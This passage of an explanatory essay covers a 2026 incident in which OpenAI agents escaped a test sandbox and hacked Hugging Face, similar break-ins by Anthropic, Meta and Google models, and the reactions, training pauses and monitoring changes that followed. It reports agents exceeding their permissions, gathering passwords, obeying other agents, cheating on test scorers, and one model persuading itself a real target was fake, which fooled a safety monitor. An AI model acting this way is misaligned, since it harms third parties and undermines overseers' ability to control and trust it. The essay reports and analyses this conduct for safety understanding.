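Scott Alexander's round-up for Astral Codex Ten includes people who were alarmed for quite different reasons, and some who were not very alarmed.

The economist Tyler Cowen, as Alexander reads him, took comfort from how little harm the agents had done. Alexander compared this to a patient who learns he has early-stage cancer and decides it can't be serious because his first symptom is only a mild cough. Alexander is right that one mild case is poor evidence about the worst case. But doctors know how cancer progresses because they have watched it many times, and nobody has that kind of experience with runaway agents. Alexander relies instead on AI's steady improvement and the known damage that hacking can do, which seems reasonable.

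Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, cautioned worried people against concluding from the incident that current alignment techniques don't work, as many were doing. He suspected that OpenAI had not applied any alignment training to some of the models, in which case the incident did not test those techniques. His colleague Ryan Greenblatt later helped investigate. As the investigators understood it, neither model was a "helpful-only" version, meaning one trained to comply with whatever people ask.

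That does not show how much alignment training the research prototype had received, and OpenAI removed some details of the prototype's training from the investigators' report. About 95 per cent of the agents ran on the prototype, so Shlegeris's caution still applies to most of what happened. It applies much less to the other agents, which ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI was selling to the public.

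Beth Barnes of METR thought OpenAI deserved some credit because testing models with their refusals turned down is risky for the company that does it, while everyone else benefits from knowing what the models can do. She also praised OpenAI for not training its models to keep bad thoughts out of their written reasoning, since such training might only teach them to hide those thoughts. Without that policy, investigators might have found far fewer agents writing that they were out of bounds.

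Alexander learned little from the break-in because he had expected something like it for years. He found it hard to "inhabit the worldview" of people whose minds it changed, but he was glad that it changed them. He thinks most people take an obvious problem seriously only once it happens, and that small disasters offer "a few extra chances" to respond. He doesn't expect a real superintelligence to give people those chances, since it would also understand that small disasters make people take the problem seriously.

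Alexander also quotes an argument about what to do next. Roon, a pseudonymous OpenAI researcher who seemed shaken by the incident, doubted that one company could achieve much by slowing down alone. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of the UK's AI Security Institute, replied that there are specific plans for slowing down everywhere. Alexander agreed with both, and guessed that removing any one company would slow progress by less than 10 per cent because its researchers would go to work for the others.

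### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures that day, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and Willison counted 1,324 a few days later. The signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

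The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They want the means to slow down "if it ever becomes necessary" (Fortune, 2026), but are not asking anyone to slow down yet. Shakeel Hashim, the editor of Transformer, thought the main point was to let everyone know that the others might agree to stop. He thought competition between American companies was the easier half of the problem, since the government could regulate them all at once. An agreement with China would need a treaty and a way for each side to check that the other was complying.

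The letter's stated reason is the prospect of automated AI research, although Alexander discusses it in the same post as the incident and the timing makes it easy to read as a response. The text, reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, opens with the leading companies' belief that they "could be close to automating AI research", and the request to the government is also about automated AI development. Neither passage mentions Hugging Face or an escape. The organizers may well have started before 21 July, since more than a thousand signatures from competing companies take time to collect.

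The incident probably made some people more willing to sign the letter, though that is a guess. A firmer link appears in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on 9 September, which discusses break-ins by the company's own models. Anthropic, which had endorsed the letter, cites the difficulty of predicting how models will behave as one reason to support pacing.

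Alexander put the chance that OpenAI and Anthropic were secretly behind the letter at about 30 per cent. The day after the letter came out, Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI's involvement made the letter less of a staff revolt than it looked.

### Anthropic's simulation

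Fiora Starlight, another writer in Alexander's round-up, thought OpenAI had a particular problem and pointed out that Anthropic had produced no comparable "warning shots", though Anthropic produced at least one within days.

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that in six of them, or about one in 23,500, Claude models had broken into real systems belonging to three organizations. The two organizations that Anthropic had managed to reach had not noticed. Willison (2026) thought such incidents were "turning into something of a pattern".

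Anthropic's models had a better excuse than OpenAI's. Anthropic had told them that they were in a simulation and had no internet access. But a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside company that built the tests, had left a connection open, so the models, each working alone, did not have to break out of anything. At least at first, it was natural for them to assume that everything they could reach was part of the exercise.

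What they did when the evidence pointed the other way varied:

- **Claude Opus 4.7** attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. It recognized that the company was real and carried on.
- **Claude Mythos 5** published a booby-trapped software package in a public repository, and 15 outside systems ran it within about an hour. The model had reasoned that on the real internet this would be "NOT okay". It then talked itself into believing that the setting was fake, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026.
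- **An internal research model** broke into one company's application, realized that it was real and stopped.

In July, Anthropic said all this was closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. In September it took that back, saying it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

Anthropic's researchers had tested Mythos 5's excuse that it believed it was in a simulation. They re-ran the model from points in the original transcript, with clearer signs that the setting was real. It mostly kept attacking unless the evidence was unambiguous. Copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same evidence without the history were much more likely to recognize that the system was real. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning. The model seems to have believed it was in a simulation because that belief let it finish the task.

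When Anthropic re-ran the research model, it usually continued the attack, so its earlier decision to stop may have been luck. In a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 incident, two newer models took a severely harmful action about 30 per cent of the time, compared with roughly 80 per cent for Mythos 5. That is an improvement, but hardly a safe level. Anthropic also found that one of its new monitors, which reads a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the monitor also found the model's reasoning convincing.

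The simulation story still excuses something. Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorized the attack.

### More cases

By September Anthropic had searched about 481 million transcripts and found a fourth incident, from January, but no others as serious. Meta confirmed a case in August, which CNN reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026). Google confirmed one in September, which had three victims according to The Indian Express in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

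There had been signs earlier in the year. AFP mentions that in March, developers affiliated with Alibaba caught a model trying to mine cryptocurrency after it had connected to an outside server without permission. In April, an early version of Anthropic's Mythos emailed a researcher from a sandbox that was supposed to be offline. Nolan reports, though AFP does not, that Anthropic had instructed the model to try to escape, which makes the incident a successful test rather than an accident.

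The break-in at Hugging Face was one of several similar cases, though it was by far the largest and the only one known to involve agents working together on such a scale. The OpenAI and Anthropic cases all happened during tests of hacking skill, when the usual filters were off and somebody had told the model to attack something, which limits what we can conclude from them. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. Attacking the wrong computer is a smaller step for a model that has been told to attack computers than for one doing an unrelated task.

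### Crowcroft's reply

Jon Crowcroft, a Cambridge professor, saw no evidence that the escape had anything to do with superintelligence or the singularity. "To be honest, that was incompetence on both sides," he told Live Science. He said the model "wasn't properly sandboxed", which he put down to AI companies having very little expertise in networks.

Much of the record supports him. After the incident, OpenAI at first cut off all outgoing connections from its test environment. It could have done this sooner, though this would have hindered its research somewhat. Gang Wang, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, suggested much the same remedy to AFP. Anthropic believes none of its four incidents would have happened if its tests had been isolated as intended.

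Dan Lahav, the head of Irregular, told AFP that containing such models is "a very hard research challenge". Two days after the story appeared, Anthropic told Irregular about the break-ins from its test environment. Making sure a test has no internet connection is not a hard research challenge, so Crowcroft's argument is stronger in those cases.

He is less convincing about the attack itself. He calls it "script kiddie automation", a jibe at amateurs who run other people's attack tools, and says the system got "no confidential stuff whatsoever". The jibe fits Anthropic's models, whose logs he cites and which used mostly basic methods. OpenAI's agents, however, found previously unknown flaws. They also downloaded four private code repositories from Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's technical report. The trading programs he gives as an example of routine sandboxing do not normally spend days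 trying to escape.

### Bad engineering and bad behaviour

The break-in at Hugging Face required both a hole in the sandbox and agents that would exploit it, so the engineering failure doesn't excuse what the agents did. Either better engineering or better-behaved agents would have prevented the break-in. Crowcroft's argument is a good answer to anyone who sees superintelligence in the incident, but Ladish's warning requires only models that can do harm and don't reliably stop when they should.

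Anthropic still believes that proper isolation would have prevented its incidents, and it now also thinks Claude should behave well "when other layers fail".

A case at the UK's AI Security Institute shows why isolation isn't enough on its own. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the institute reported on 4 August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet during a test. The model was again running without its usual safeguards, but this time the test called for internet access, so there was no barrier that an engineer could have set up incorrectly.

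Many agents work under similar conditions after release. People give them access to email, files and the web because the agents need it to do their jobs, so a better test sandbox no longer protects anyone. Customers get filters and monitors that these tests lacked, and Anthropic says its filters would have blocked its three main incidents. But that protection lasts only as long as the filters keep up with the models' abilities.

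Incompetence alone would be worrying. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University told AFP that companies should treat their test environments like laboratories that hold dangerous viruses. He still wanted them to run tests with safeguards lowered, which requires very good containment. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company paused training for a second time in late September because its agents had escaped from a sandbox again. The security upgrades OpenAI made after the Hugging Face break-in had not been enough.

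## What did Altman and OpenAI say and do about the incident?

Altman treated the break-in as a warning. He called the singularity "hugely positive" on a podcast released on a Saturday, and by the following Tuesday he had discussed the break-in on two other podcasts. On the second of those, he said that AI development might have to slow down.

### Two more podcasts

On Monday 27 July, Altman appeared on the podcast of the start-up investor Y Combinator. Business Insider's *Sam Altman says the Hugging Face hack is a reminder* quotes him as calling the hack a "real reminder" of what is at stake in "loss of control incidents". A Chinese report based on that story, IT之家's *奥尔特曼谈OpenAI模型入侵Hugging Face* (2026), adds that he admitted OpenAI had made mistakes. He said anyone who felt no fear or awe about the break-in was not taking it seriously enough.

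The lesson Altman drew was mostly about power. He said it would be very frightening if one company, person or model had more power than everyone and everything else on Earth combined. He thought nobody should have to live within one company's moral outlook, and that security would improve if more people could build defences.

The break-in gives his point about defences some support, because Hugging Face had to analyse the attack with a model that anyone can download. Otherwise, the break-in is an odd argument against concentrated power. The agents got out because OpenAI lost track of them, and ten more companies with models this capable could make the same mistake. OpenAI's account of 26 August lists the spread of such abilities as a danger, because other people may use them to attack on purpose.

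Altman also discussed the incident on a second podcast, Invest Like the Best, hosted by Patrick O'Shaughnessy. Forkast dates his comments there to 28 July. *Altman Calls for Pacing AI Development* (Park, 2026) quotes him as calling the break-in "extremely sci-fi" and saying that no earlier security incident had affected him so "viscerally". He said "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society has time to adapt to what the models can do. According to the show notes, the incident took up a little over three minutes of the nearly hour-long interview.

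Park describes this as a reversal, because in 2023 Altman had criticized an open letter that called for a pause in AI development. But Park quotes him as complaining that the letter was "missing most technical nuance about where we need the pause". Altman had become more willing to slow down, though he had never ruled out a pause.

On the same podcast, Altman said he was "terrified of a world" in which people use real fears about AI to argue that "only this small group of people can have it". On Relentless he had called some rival companies' visions "quite terrifying". Both times, he was probably criticizing the idea of a few companies keeping AI to themselves. He told O'Shaughnessy that much of the talk about safety was "well-founded", but he suspected some of it came from people who wanted to concentrate power, perhaps without quite realizing it.

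### Brockman's answers

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, spoke to journalists in New York on 23 July, two days after the company admitted its part in the break-in. He said the incident was, to some extent, "indicative of just the moment that we're in" (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI President says rogue AI attack on Hugging Face ‘is indicative’*). He suggested that models had become good at so many things that it was hard to keep track of any one of them.

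Brockman then said the incident showed that OpenAI's models were very good at cybersecurity. He wanted defenders to have them, and imagined a world where defenders could use ten times as much computing power as anyone else. A journalist asked whether it worried him that Hugging Face had needed a Chinese model to investigate the attack. Brockman did not answer directly and repeated that defenders should have good tools.

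Altman said little about what had gone wrong. He said OpenAI was taking the incident "very seriously" and was examining every part of its process. The company had known for only three days that the agents were its own, so he may not have had much more to say. But he was willing to discuss the parts of the incident that made OpenAI's products look useful.

Other people wanted the details quickly. *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, who wanted the industry to learn from the incident "rather than blowing past it". John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who now works for a competitor, asked for a detailed transcript. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research posted 13 points that he thought OpenAI should explain. Five days later OpenAI announced that Redwood would help investigate, and Greenblatt went on to write the outside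 report with two co-authors.

### What Delangue asked for

On 25 July, Clem Delangue demanded all the traces and logs that the agents had left, and $100 million of computing power to help Hugging Face's community build defences with the best models, open or closed. That sum was more than six times the highest estimate that experts had given Forlini for the computing cost of OpenAI's own investigation. OpenAI posted on X the same day that it was conducting "a thorough review", ITPro reported.

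Delangue's first demand was for everything, and OpenAI met it in part. It contributed to Hugging Face's post-mortem, and in August it published a timeline with many short quotations from the agents' reasoning and messages. The timeline gave the public far more than it had in July, but OpenAI chose the quotations. The outside investigators could work from the transcripts themselves.

Neither the July updates nor the August account mentions the $100 million in computing power. OpenAI had brought Hugging Face into its trusted access programme by 21 July, four days before Delangue's post, and said it was helping the company use OpenAI's models to improve its defences. Access to a model helps a company's security team, but it does much less for the wider community that Delangue wanted to equip.

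### The training pause

OpenAI first stopped its most advanced models from running in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It restored a more limited way of running code fairly soon, then reviewed the remaining work case by case. It also withdrew the research prototype responsible for most of the attack. Altman told O'Shaughnessy that training on that model had stopped, according to Semafor's *AI leaders back calls for US to pace tech development* (2026).

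OpenAI announced a larger pause on 18 August. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company had halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, while smaller runs continued so that staff could check how the models behaved.

Forlini (2026) writes in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that the company had never before paused development over safety. Forkast made the broader claim that no leading laboratory had ever stopped its largest training effort for this reason. But OpenAI called the run "planned", and Sources' *Sam Altman on OpenAI’s next model and the AI backlash* describes it as delayed, so OpenAI probably did not abandon a run halfway through. A delay still puts a company at a disadvantage when competitors are training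 their own models.

The break-in was only one of the reasons. On 7 August OpenAI had concluded that Astra, its next generation of models, might be good enough at cyberattacks to reach the "Critical" level in the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. Astra had played no part in the break-in. According to Forlini, the policy already committed OpenAI to pausing development at that level, so the company was partly keeping an old promise. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI was also rewriting the policy, most of which dated from 2023.

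OpenAI was inconsistent about how much the break-in influenced its new safeguards. On 18 August, it told reporters that they were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but that the incident had made them more urgent. On 26 August, it wrote that it was strengthening its safeguards "in response to this incident" and, separately, because of Astra. The later account is more convincing because many of the changes address exactly what went wrong in July.

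Altman presented the pause as a matter of principle. "Getting AI safety right is more important than any company's momentum," he told Alex Heath, who writes Sources. He also told Heath OpenAI's unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment". Anthropic had said a few days earlier its safeguards made a pause unnecessary, so OpenAI was slowing down without its main rival.

OpenAI may also have had trouble keeping its staff. Johannes Heidecke, who ran safety systems, and several other people who had worked on safety or ethics had recently left. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, thought OpenAI was making a legitimate effort and that more researchers would have left without the pause. Axios pointed out that neither company was actually stopping.

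### Closer monitoring

OpenAI's monitors had not covered the July tests because the company had concentrated them on what it considered its riskiest work. That apparently did not include a test in which agents with lowered safeguards were told to attack software. Delangue told Forlini that closely watching agents' logs was "101 of agent monitoring".

Under the new rules, OpenAI must monitor all reinforcement learning and all tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. For Astra, the rule covers any use of tools, including staff's ordinary work. Simple detectors check the model's internal activity as it produces each small piece of text. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful AI systems, which search the model's actions and written reasoning for problems such as data theft or attempts to bypass a safeguard.

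OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of the system finding something worrying. Staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that a serious alert is false, and if they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. If both steps take the full 30 minutes, agents working at the average pace of the Hugging Face break-in could carry out about 160 more actions before the pause. In July, the agents had eleven days before OpenAI identified them. The company says it eventually wants the most severe alerts to shut agents down automatically.

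OpenAI estimates that this monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing power as the work it monitors. The monitoring relies partly on the agents' written reasoning, which does not always accurately reflect why a model acts. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company had designed its training to make models less likely to learn to lie in that reasoning.

The rule that staff should pause when in doubt may matter more than the detectors. In June, staff saw agents use the message board and let a test continue. Under the rule, they would have needed to show that nothing was wrong before continuing.

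### "Warning shot"

OpenAI made its strongest statement in its full account of 26 August, where it called the incident a "warning shot" for the company "and for the world". It meant that, without proper safeguards, capable agents could now get around technical barriers, work together through unapproved channels and do dangerous things that no person had told them to do. It also wrote that the incident "should never have occurred" and that models now had abilities that made loss-of-control incidents possible.

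This was much franker than the announcement of 21 July. OpenAI now treated its agents' behaviour as a large part of the problem and explained how it would train future models differently.

The July agents had kept working on tasks that looked impossible, so OpenAI was expanding training that rewards a model for recognizing a broken task and then asking for help or stopping safely. Some of the agents had followed orders from other agents without the authority to give them, so OpenAI was building exercises to teach models to distrust such orders. It was also training models to stay within their original permissions during long tasks, even if they found a password or another agent tried to persuade them to exceed those permissions.

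These are sensible responses to what the agents did. It is less clear whether they will work, because a model may learn to stop during training exercises and still behave badly in unfamiliar settings. OpenAI acknowledged that future incidents may not resemble this one.

### Astra and September

Altman sounded calmer a week later. On 2 September, at a summit of technology ministers in North Carolina, he told Axios (2026) that he expected progress on safety to set the pace of OpenAI's work from then on. He said we were "sailing in unknown waters", but also that he did not want to "go too doomer" and that "it has all gone quite well so far".

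Altman was wary of people treating the Hugging Face break-in as "one incident that people can project all sorts of things onto". He thought the speed at which the models were improving was a better reason for caution. This is compatible with OpenAI's "warning shot" statement but differs in emphasis, because a warning shot is a single incident from which people are supposed to draw a larger conclusion.

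OpenAI released Astra within days, about a month after deciding that the model might be dangerous enough to justify a pause. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded just before the announcement, Brockman called Astra OpenAI's "most aligned model yet". He said safety, security and alignment were becoming "almost the bottleneck" to development. OpenAI had moved a quarter of its production engineers to securing its own systems and used Astra to look for weaknesses in them.

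The interviewer asked why OpenAI hadn't done this earlier. Since February, OpenAI had been telling other companies to prepare for models that were good at hacking, yet it had not used such a model to test its own sandbox. Brockman replied that the tests did have a sandbox, and that OpenAI had started thinking early in the year about how to build the most secure one it could. He did not say whether the ExploitGym tests ran in that one. Either that sandbox was less secure than its builders thought, or OpenAI ran one of its riskiest tests without its best protection.

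Brockman conceded that a couple of months earlier "could have also been the time" to do this work, but thought weaker models would have made much less progress. That is a poor excuse for this particular failure, because OpenAI already had a model that could find the holes in the sandbox, which is how the agents got out.

On 15 September Altman talked about the break-in again at Dreamforce, a conference run by the software company Salesforce. *“The world is right to be afraid,” Sam Altman says* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he called it the worst accident OpenAI had seen. In Constantin's paraphrase, he described the model responsible as "an older model". It was older than Astra, but OpenAI was still training it that spring.

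The line in Constantin's headline is about the power of AI companies. Altman said the world was right to be afraid that a few of them "could get too much power" over the economy and over what people believe. He named a loss-of-control accident as the other great danger and said the industry had to follow a "narrow path" between the two. He also thought no company should make its own safety depend on what its rivals do.

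### Do the two tones conflict?

Altman could call the singularity "hugely positive" on one podcast and describe a frightening accident on another without contradicting himself. He thinks AI will do people an enormous amount of good if they keep control of it and nobody ends up owning too much of it. *The Gentle Singularity* set out both conditions a year before the break-in.

Altman sounds too confident. If the path is narrow, people could easily miss it, and "hugely positive" is only a hope about what happens if they don't. On Relentless, at least in the lines that reporters quoted, he presented it as a forecast. "It has all gone quite well so far" is also too confident, because agents broke into another company while nobody noticed, and that is not going well even if the damage was small.

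Each time Altman expresses alarm, he also comes back to the danger of leaving AI in too few hands. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026) reports that he warned about this on another podcast on 23 August, a few days after OpenAI announced its pause. The fear is reasonable, and he seems to have held it for some time, but it is also convenient for a company that wants to sell its models to everyone and whose main competitor has sometimes held models back.

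The two fears can call for opposite policies. Someone worried mainly about loss of control might want few organizations to have the most capable models and regulators to watch them closely, while someone worried mainly about concentrated power would want the models to spread. In September Altman backed a call from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, for the leading companies to cooperate on slowing down. But *Sam Altman says people need to accept 'some bad things'* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that in an interview with Politico on 4 October, Altman said there was "a lot of daylight" between them on regulation. Altman wanted tough rules for "really catastrophic risks" and lighter regulation elsewhere. He would not give up the benefits of AI in return for a promise of "no major hacks".

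Altman was talking mainly about what the public might do with AI, and he has a point that rules strict enough to prevent every scam would also prevent a lot of useful work. The Hugging Face break-in is still an awkward example for him. It was a major hack but not a catastrophe, so it seems to be one of the bad things he would accept, yet he had slowed his company's research partly because of it.

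### Did the actions match?

In the first few weeks, OpenAI withdrew the model, accepted delays to its most important research and let outsiders examine an embarrassing failure. That was more than it needed to do just to look responsible. But it took five weeks to publish a full account, which was when the public first learned about the missed warnings.

OpenAI paused training for a second time in late September, after another group of agents escaped from a sandbox. In October, METR reported gaps in the system that OpenAI was using, as of 21 July, to monitor its internal agents.

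Toner had welcomed the August pause. She argued that laboratories should give themselves "enough time" to meet a reasonable standard of safety, and that "pacing" should not mean a fixed delay. By that measure, two weeks of paused training and a few more weeks of repairs were not enough, because OpenAI's agents got out again. OpenAI was right to pause a second time, but it had resumed some of its work before it could reliably contain its agents.

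## Does the incident show that the singularity has begun?

A company can lose track of its agents without a singularity having begun. Whether the break-in supports Altman depends on what "singularity" means: machines surpassing people, people losing control, events becoming unpredictable, or machines improving themselves. The break-in is decent evidence that people are losing control and weaker evidence that machines are surpassing them. It is almost no evidence of self-improvement, which drives the intelligence explosion that Good described.

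### Are the agents smarter than people?

The agents were very good at breaking into computers. They found flaws that nobody had reported in software that professionals maintain. Ryan Greenblatt (2026), one of the outside investigators, writes that within four hours the agents also worked out how to cheat on any ExploitGym task.

The agents misjudged how OpenAI was marking the test, so they then spent days on a break-in that could not raise their scores. About 700 agents took part. They were better than most people at one intellectual activity, whereas Good's machine surpasses the cleverest people at all of them.

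Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter, professors at the University of Sydney, doubt that the comparison makes sense. The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* quotes them as writing that there is "no single ladder that humans and machines are climbing", and that AI is far better than people at some tasks and "hopeless at others any child can do". If they are right, there may never be a day when machines overtake people in general. But Good's definition doesn't require a single scale. Someone could check whether a machine beats people at each activity, and so far no machine beats them at every one.

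Riemer and Peter also warn of "anthropomorphic seduction". Because these systems write like people, readers imagine a mind behind the text, and a security failure starts to "sound like an awakening". The warning is useful for anyone reading the agents' messages about their "swarm". Hugging Face would have needed to do the same cleanup whether or not the agents had minds.

### Could people still stop them?

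Brian Jackson, the analyst whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed for Fortune, accepts that escaping a sandbox would be part of a singularity. He said the other part would be AI "setting its own goals and intents" and being able to sustain itself, and "that didn't happen at all". The models were trying to complete a task people had given them, and OpenAI could still shut them down.

He is right about the off switch. OpenAI began stopping the tests on 19 July, the day an alert flagged the agents. The next day it temporarily shut down the service its models used during training, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). The agents also don't seem to have tried hard to keep themselves running. Greenblatt writes that some of them recruited others to end their own runs on purpose, so that the group could learn how the scorer worked.

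But OpenAI had the same off switch on 8 July, and for eleven days nobody realized there was a reason to use it. Few people would call that being in control. Jackson was speaking in July, before OpenAI published these dates.

The switch may also not work forever. By 19 July the agents had full administrator access to a cluster that supported the virtual machines OpenAI uses for such work. That access would be useful to an agent trying to avoid being shut down, even if these agents got it for another reason.

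Marcus argued that people at OpenAI had set the whole thing up. "It wasn't spontaneous combustion; it was a drill," he wrote. Somebody launched the test, and he thought that either a physical firewall or the ordinary filters would have prevented the break-in. In his view, a system isn't uncontrollable if it needs that much help from people.

OpenAI's later tests mostly support what he said about the filters. Break-ins fell a hundredfold under ChatGPT's usual instructions and software, and OpenAI found that its automatic review system would have flagged many of the dangerous actions in the records it checked.

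"Drill" is a less convincing word. The people who run a fire drill know that it is happening and when it is over. The agents also picked up some of their habits during training in May and June, before the July tests. OpenAI had switched off internet access and communication between agents for many of those training exercises, and the agents found ways to get both. Restoring the filters for a cyberattack test would not have undone that training. Marcus concedes that we have "poorly controlled AI", and adds that this isn't new.

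People lost control of some agents for a while and then regained it. That falls well short of Vinge's runaway. It also isn't what Marcus meant when he discussed control, because the definition he was testing concerns technological growth that "accelerates beyond human control", and a break-in has little to do with growth.

OpenAI's response to the incident is better evidence about that. The company paused training, so people can still slow the technology down, though doing so is harder than switching off a test. On 7 August OpenAI restricted work on Astra because of its possible hacking skills. Over the following week, the number of chips assigned to training Astra-class models fell by 59 per cent, but increased work on other models offset about 85 per cent of that drop.

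### Whose goals were they?

Jackson's point about goals is weaker than his point about the switch. People did set the original goal, to pass ExploitGym. But according to OpenAI, some agents stopped reasoning about what would help with their own task and began to collect access, passwords and information that might be useful to the group. One considered helping another agent and noted that "our task doesn't benefit", but thought the collective might find something useful to everyone.

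The volunteers who ended their own runs are even harder to fit into Jackson's account. Each had a task, and some gave up their chance to complete it for the sake of the others, though no person had told them to put the group first.

Still, the agents' goals had not drifted very far. They usually joined the attack to trick the scorer, but then became so busy running it that they neglected that aim. "At all" is too strong, but Jackson is right that the agents did not invent and pursue a purpose of their own.

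### Was it unpredictable?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, the Cambridge professor who saw no scheming in the incident, doesn't think AI has reached the singularity. In Al Jazeera's *Sam Altman says AI has entered 'singularity'*, he defines it as the point where AI is transforming civilization "in ways we cannot control or predict".

The break-in surprised OpenAI, but many people had expected something like it. Scott Alexander had for years, and Vinge wrote in 1993 about machines that talk their way out of confinement. Investigators also explained most of the incident within six weeks, largely by reading what the agents had written. That is hard to reconcile with Vinge's comparison to animals, which cannot explain what humans do.

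The philosopher Nick Bostrom is less sure that we would notice. The Week quotes him using the same black-hole comparison as Altman's essay, in which someone can "glide over the hole's event horizon" without noticing. This is possible, but if the crossing is imperceptible, a dramatic event such as the break-in is no better evidence that the singularity has begun than an uneventful week would have been.

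### "Always their first day at the job"

The break-in did not make the agents' models any better.

A model's abilities depend on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Using a model normally doesn't change them, so the agents that Hugging Face shut out on 13 July were running on the same model as those that had started the campaign four days earlier. They were no more intelligent, although by then they had passwords and other people's data.

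The break-in would count as self-improvement only if the agents had produced something that makes the next model better, such as a new training method, better data or a more efficient design. They produced ways to cheat on a test. The break-in shows how skilled the agents were and how badly they followed their instructions, but it doesn't show whether they could design a better model.

Training had reinforced some earlier cheating, so what the models did in May and June did change what they were like in July. But OpenAI ran the training, and no agent designed it. It may well have made the models more persistent at cheating, which isn't what Good meant by a better machine.

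Bostrom thinks AI is showing the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement but still lacks continual learning, the ability to keep picking things up on the job. He compares using today's AI to working with a brilliant, very well-educated recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job".

The agents' message board partly made up for this, because each agent could start from what earlier ones had discovered. But the knowledge was stored on the board, and the agents didn't retain it themselves as a person usually would. When OpenAI wiped the board in early July, the notes were lost, and the agents had to build another board and fill it again.

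### AI that works on AI

The "Darwin Gödel Machine", which Fortune described in 2025, is a better example of self-improvement than the break-in. The computer scientist Jeff Clune and the Japanese company Sakana AI built the system, which tests a coding agent on a benchmark, has the agent study the logs of its own performance, and uses the findings to rewrite the agent's code. The underlying language model stays the same, so this self-improvement is also limited, but the agent is at least working on itself.

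Der Spiegel (2026) reports that Clune thinks self-improving AI is about where AI-generated images were ten years ago, shortly before they became good. Zitong Yang, who wrote his Stanford doctoral thesis on the subject, told the magazine in June that self-improving AI still depends on people.

The AI companies agreed with Yang at the time. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic wrote of recursive self-improvement, "We are not there yet." In August, Axios reported in *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* that people were still choosing the research goals, checking the results and running the computers.

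In September Anthropic estimated that Claude had led about 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) explains that Anthropic used a scale from Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Claude counted as leading work at the second-highest level, where AI does most of a task from a general instruction and a person only supervises. None of the work had reached the top level.

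Anthropic sampled about 15,000 research tasks from its July records and sorted them into categories. Claude then looked into how people and AI did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the level. The results could be biased upward because Claude was assessing its own contribution and Anthropic, which sells Claude, may benefit from a high result. But the same bias was probably present in February, so it can hardly explain most of the increase.

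OpenAI's figures from the same month show a similar change. Before June, agents worked fewer hours than its research staff. By mid-August, the staff were using 3.1 working days of agent time for every working day of human time. Researchers ask one another for help less often, and one team has stopped holding the sessions where people brought broken experiments.

Over the previous six months, people still had to intervene at least once in more than half of the tasks that the agents completed successfully and that would take a person four to eight hours. Only a tiny part of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern" and hoped to have an automated researcher by March 2028. It also wrote that it did not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely.

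### Is AI making AI research faster?

Hours of agent time measure effort, and more effort doesn't always mean faster progress. METR tried to measure the effect on progress. From August to October, a small METR team spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic, examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its earlier pace, and tentatively estimated that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. On that estimate, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 or 1.8 times the earlier one.

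METR's estimates of how much the pace had risen ranged from a factor of 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and the figure fell to 1.4 when it included other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

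According to the website Globaia, METR found that the speed-up came mainly from AI helping researchers. AI could not yet make very important contributions to the central parts of training on its own, though Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life".

Doubling the pace of research once is a big change, but an intelligence explosion would require faster research to produce AI that speeds up research again. Each speedup would also have to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding improvements, which Thorstad raised as an objection to Good. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but a year of further acceleration could still fall far short of an intelligence explosion.

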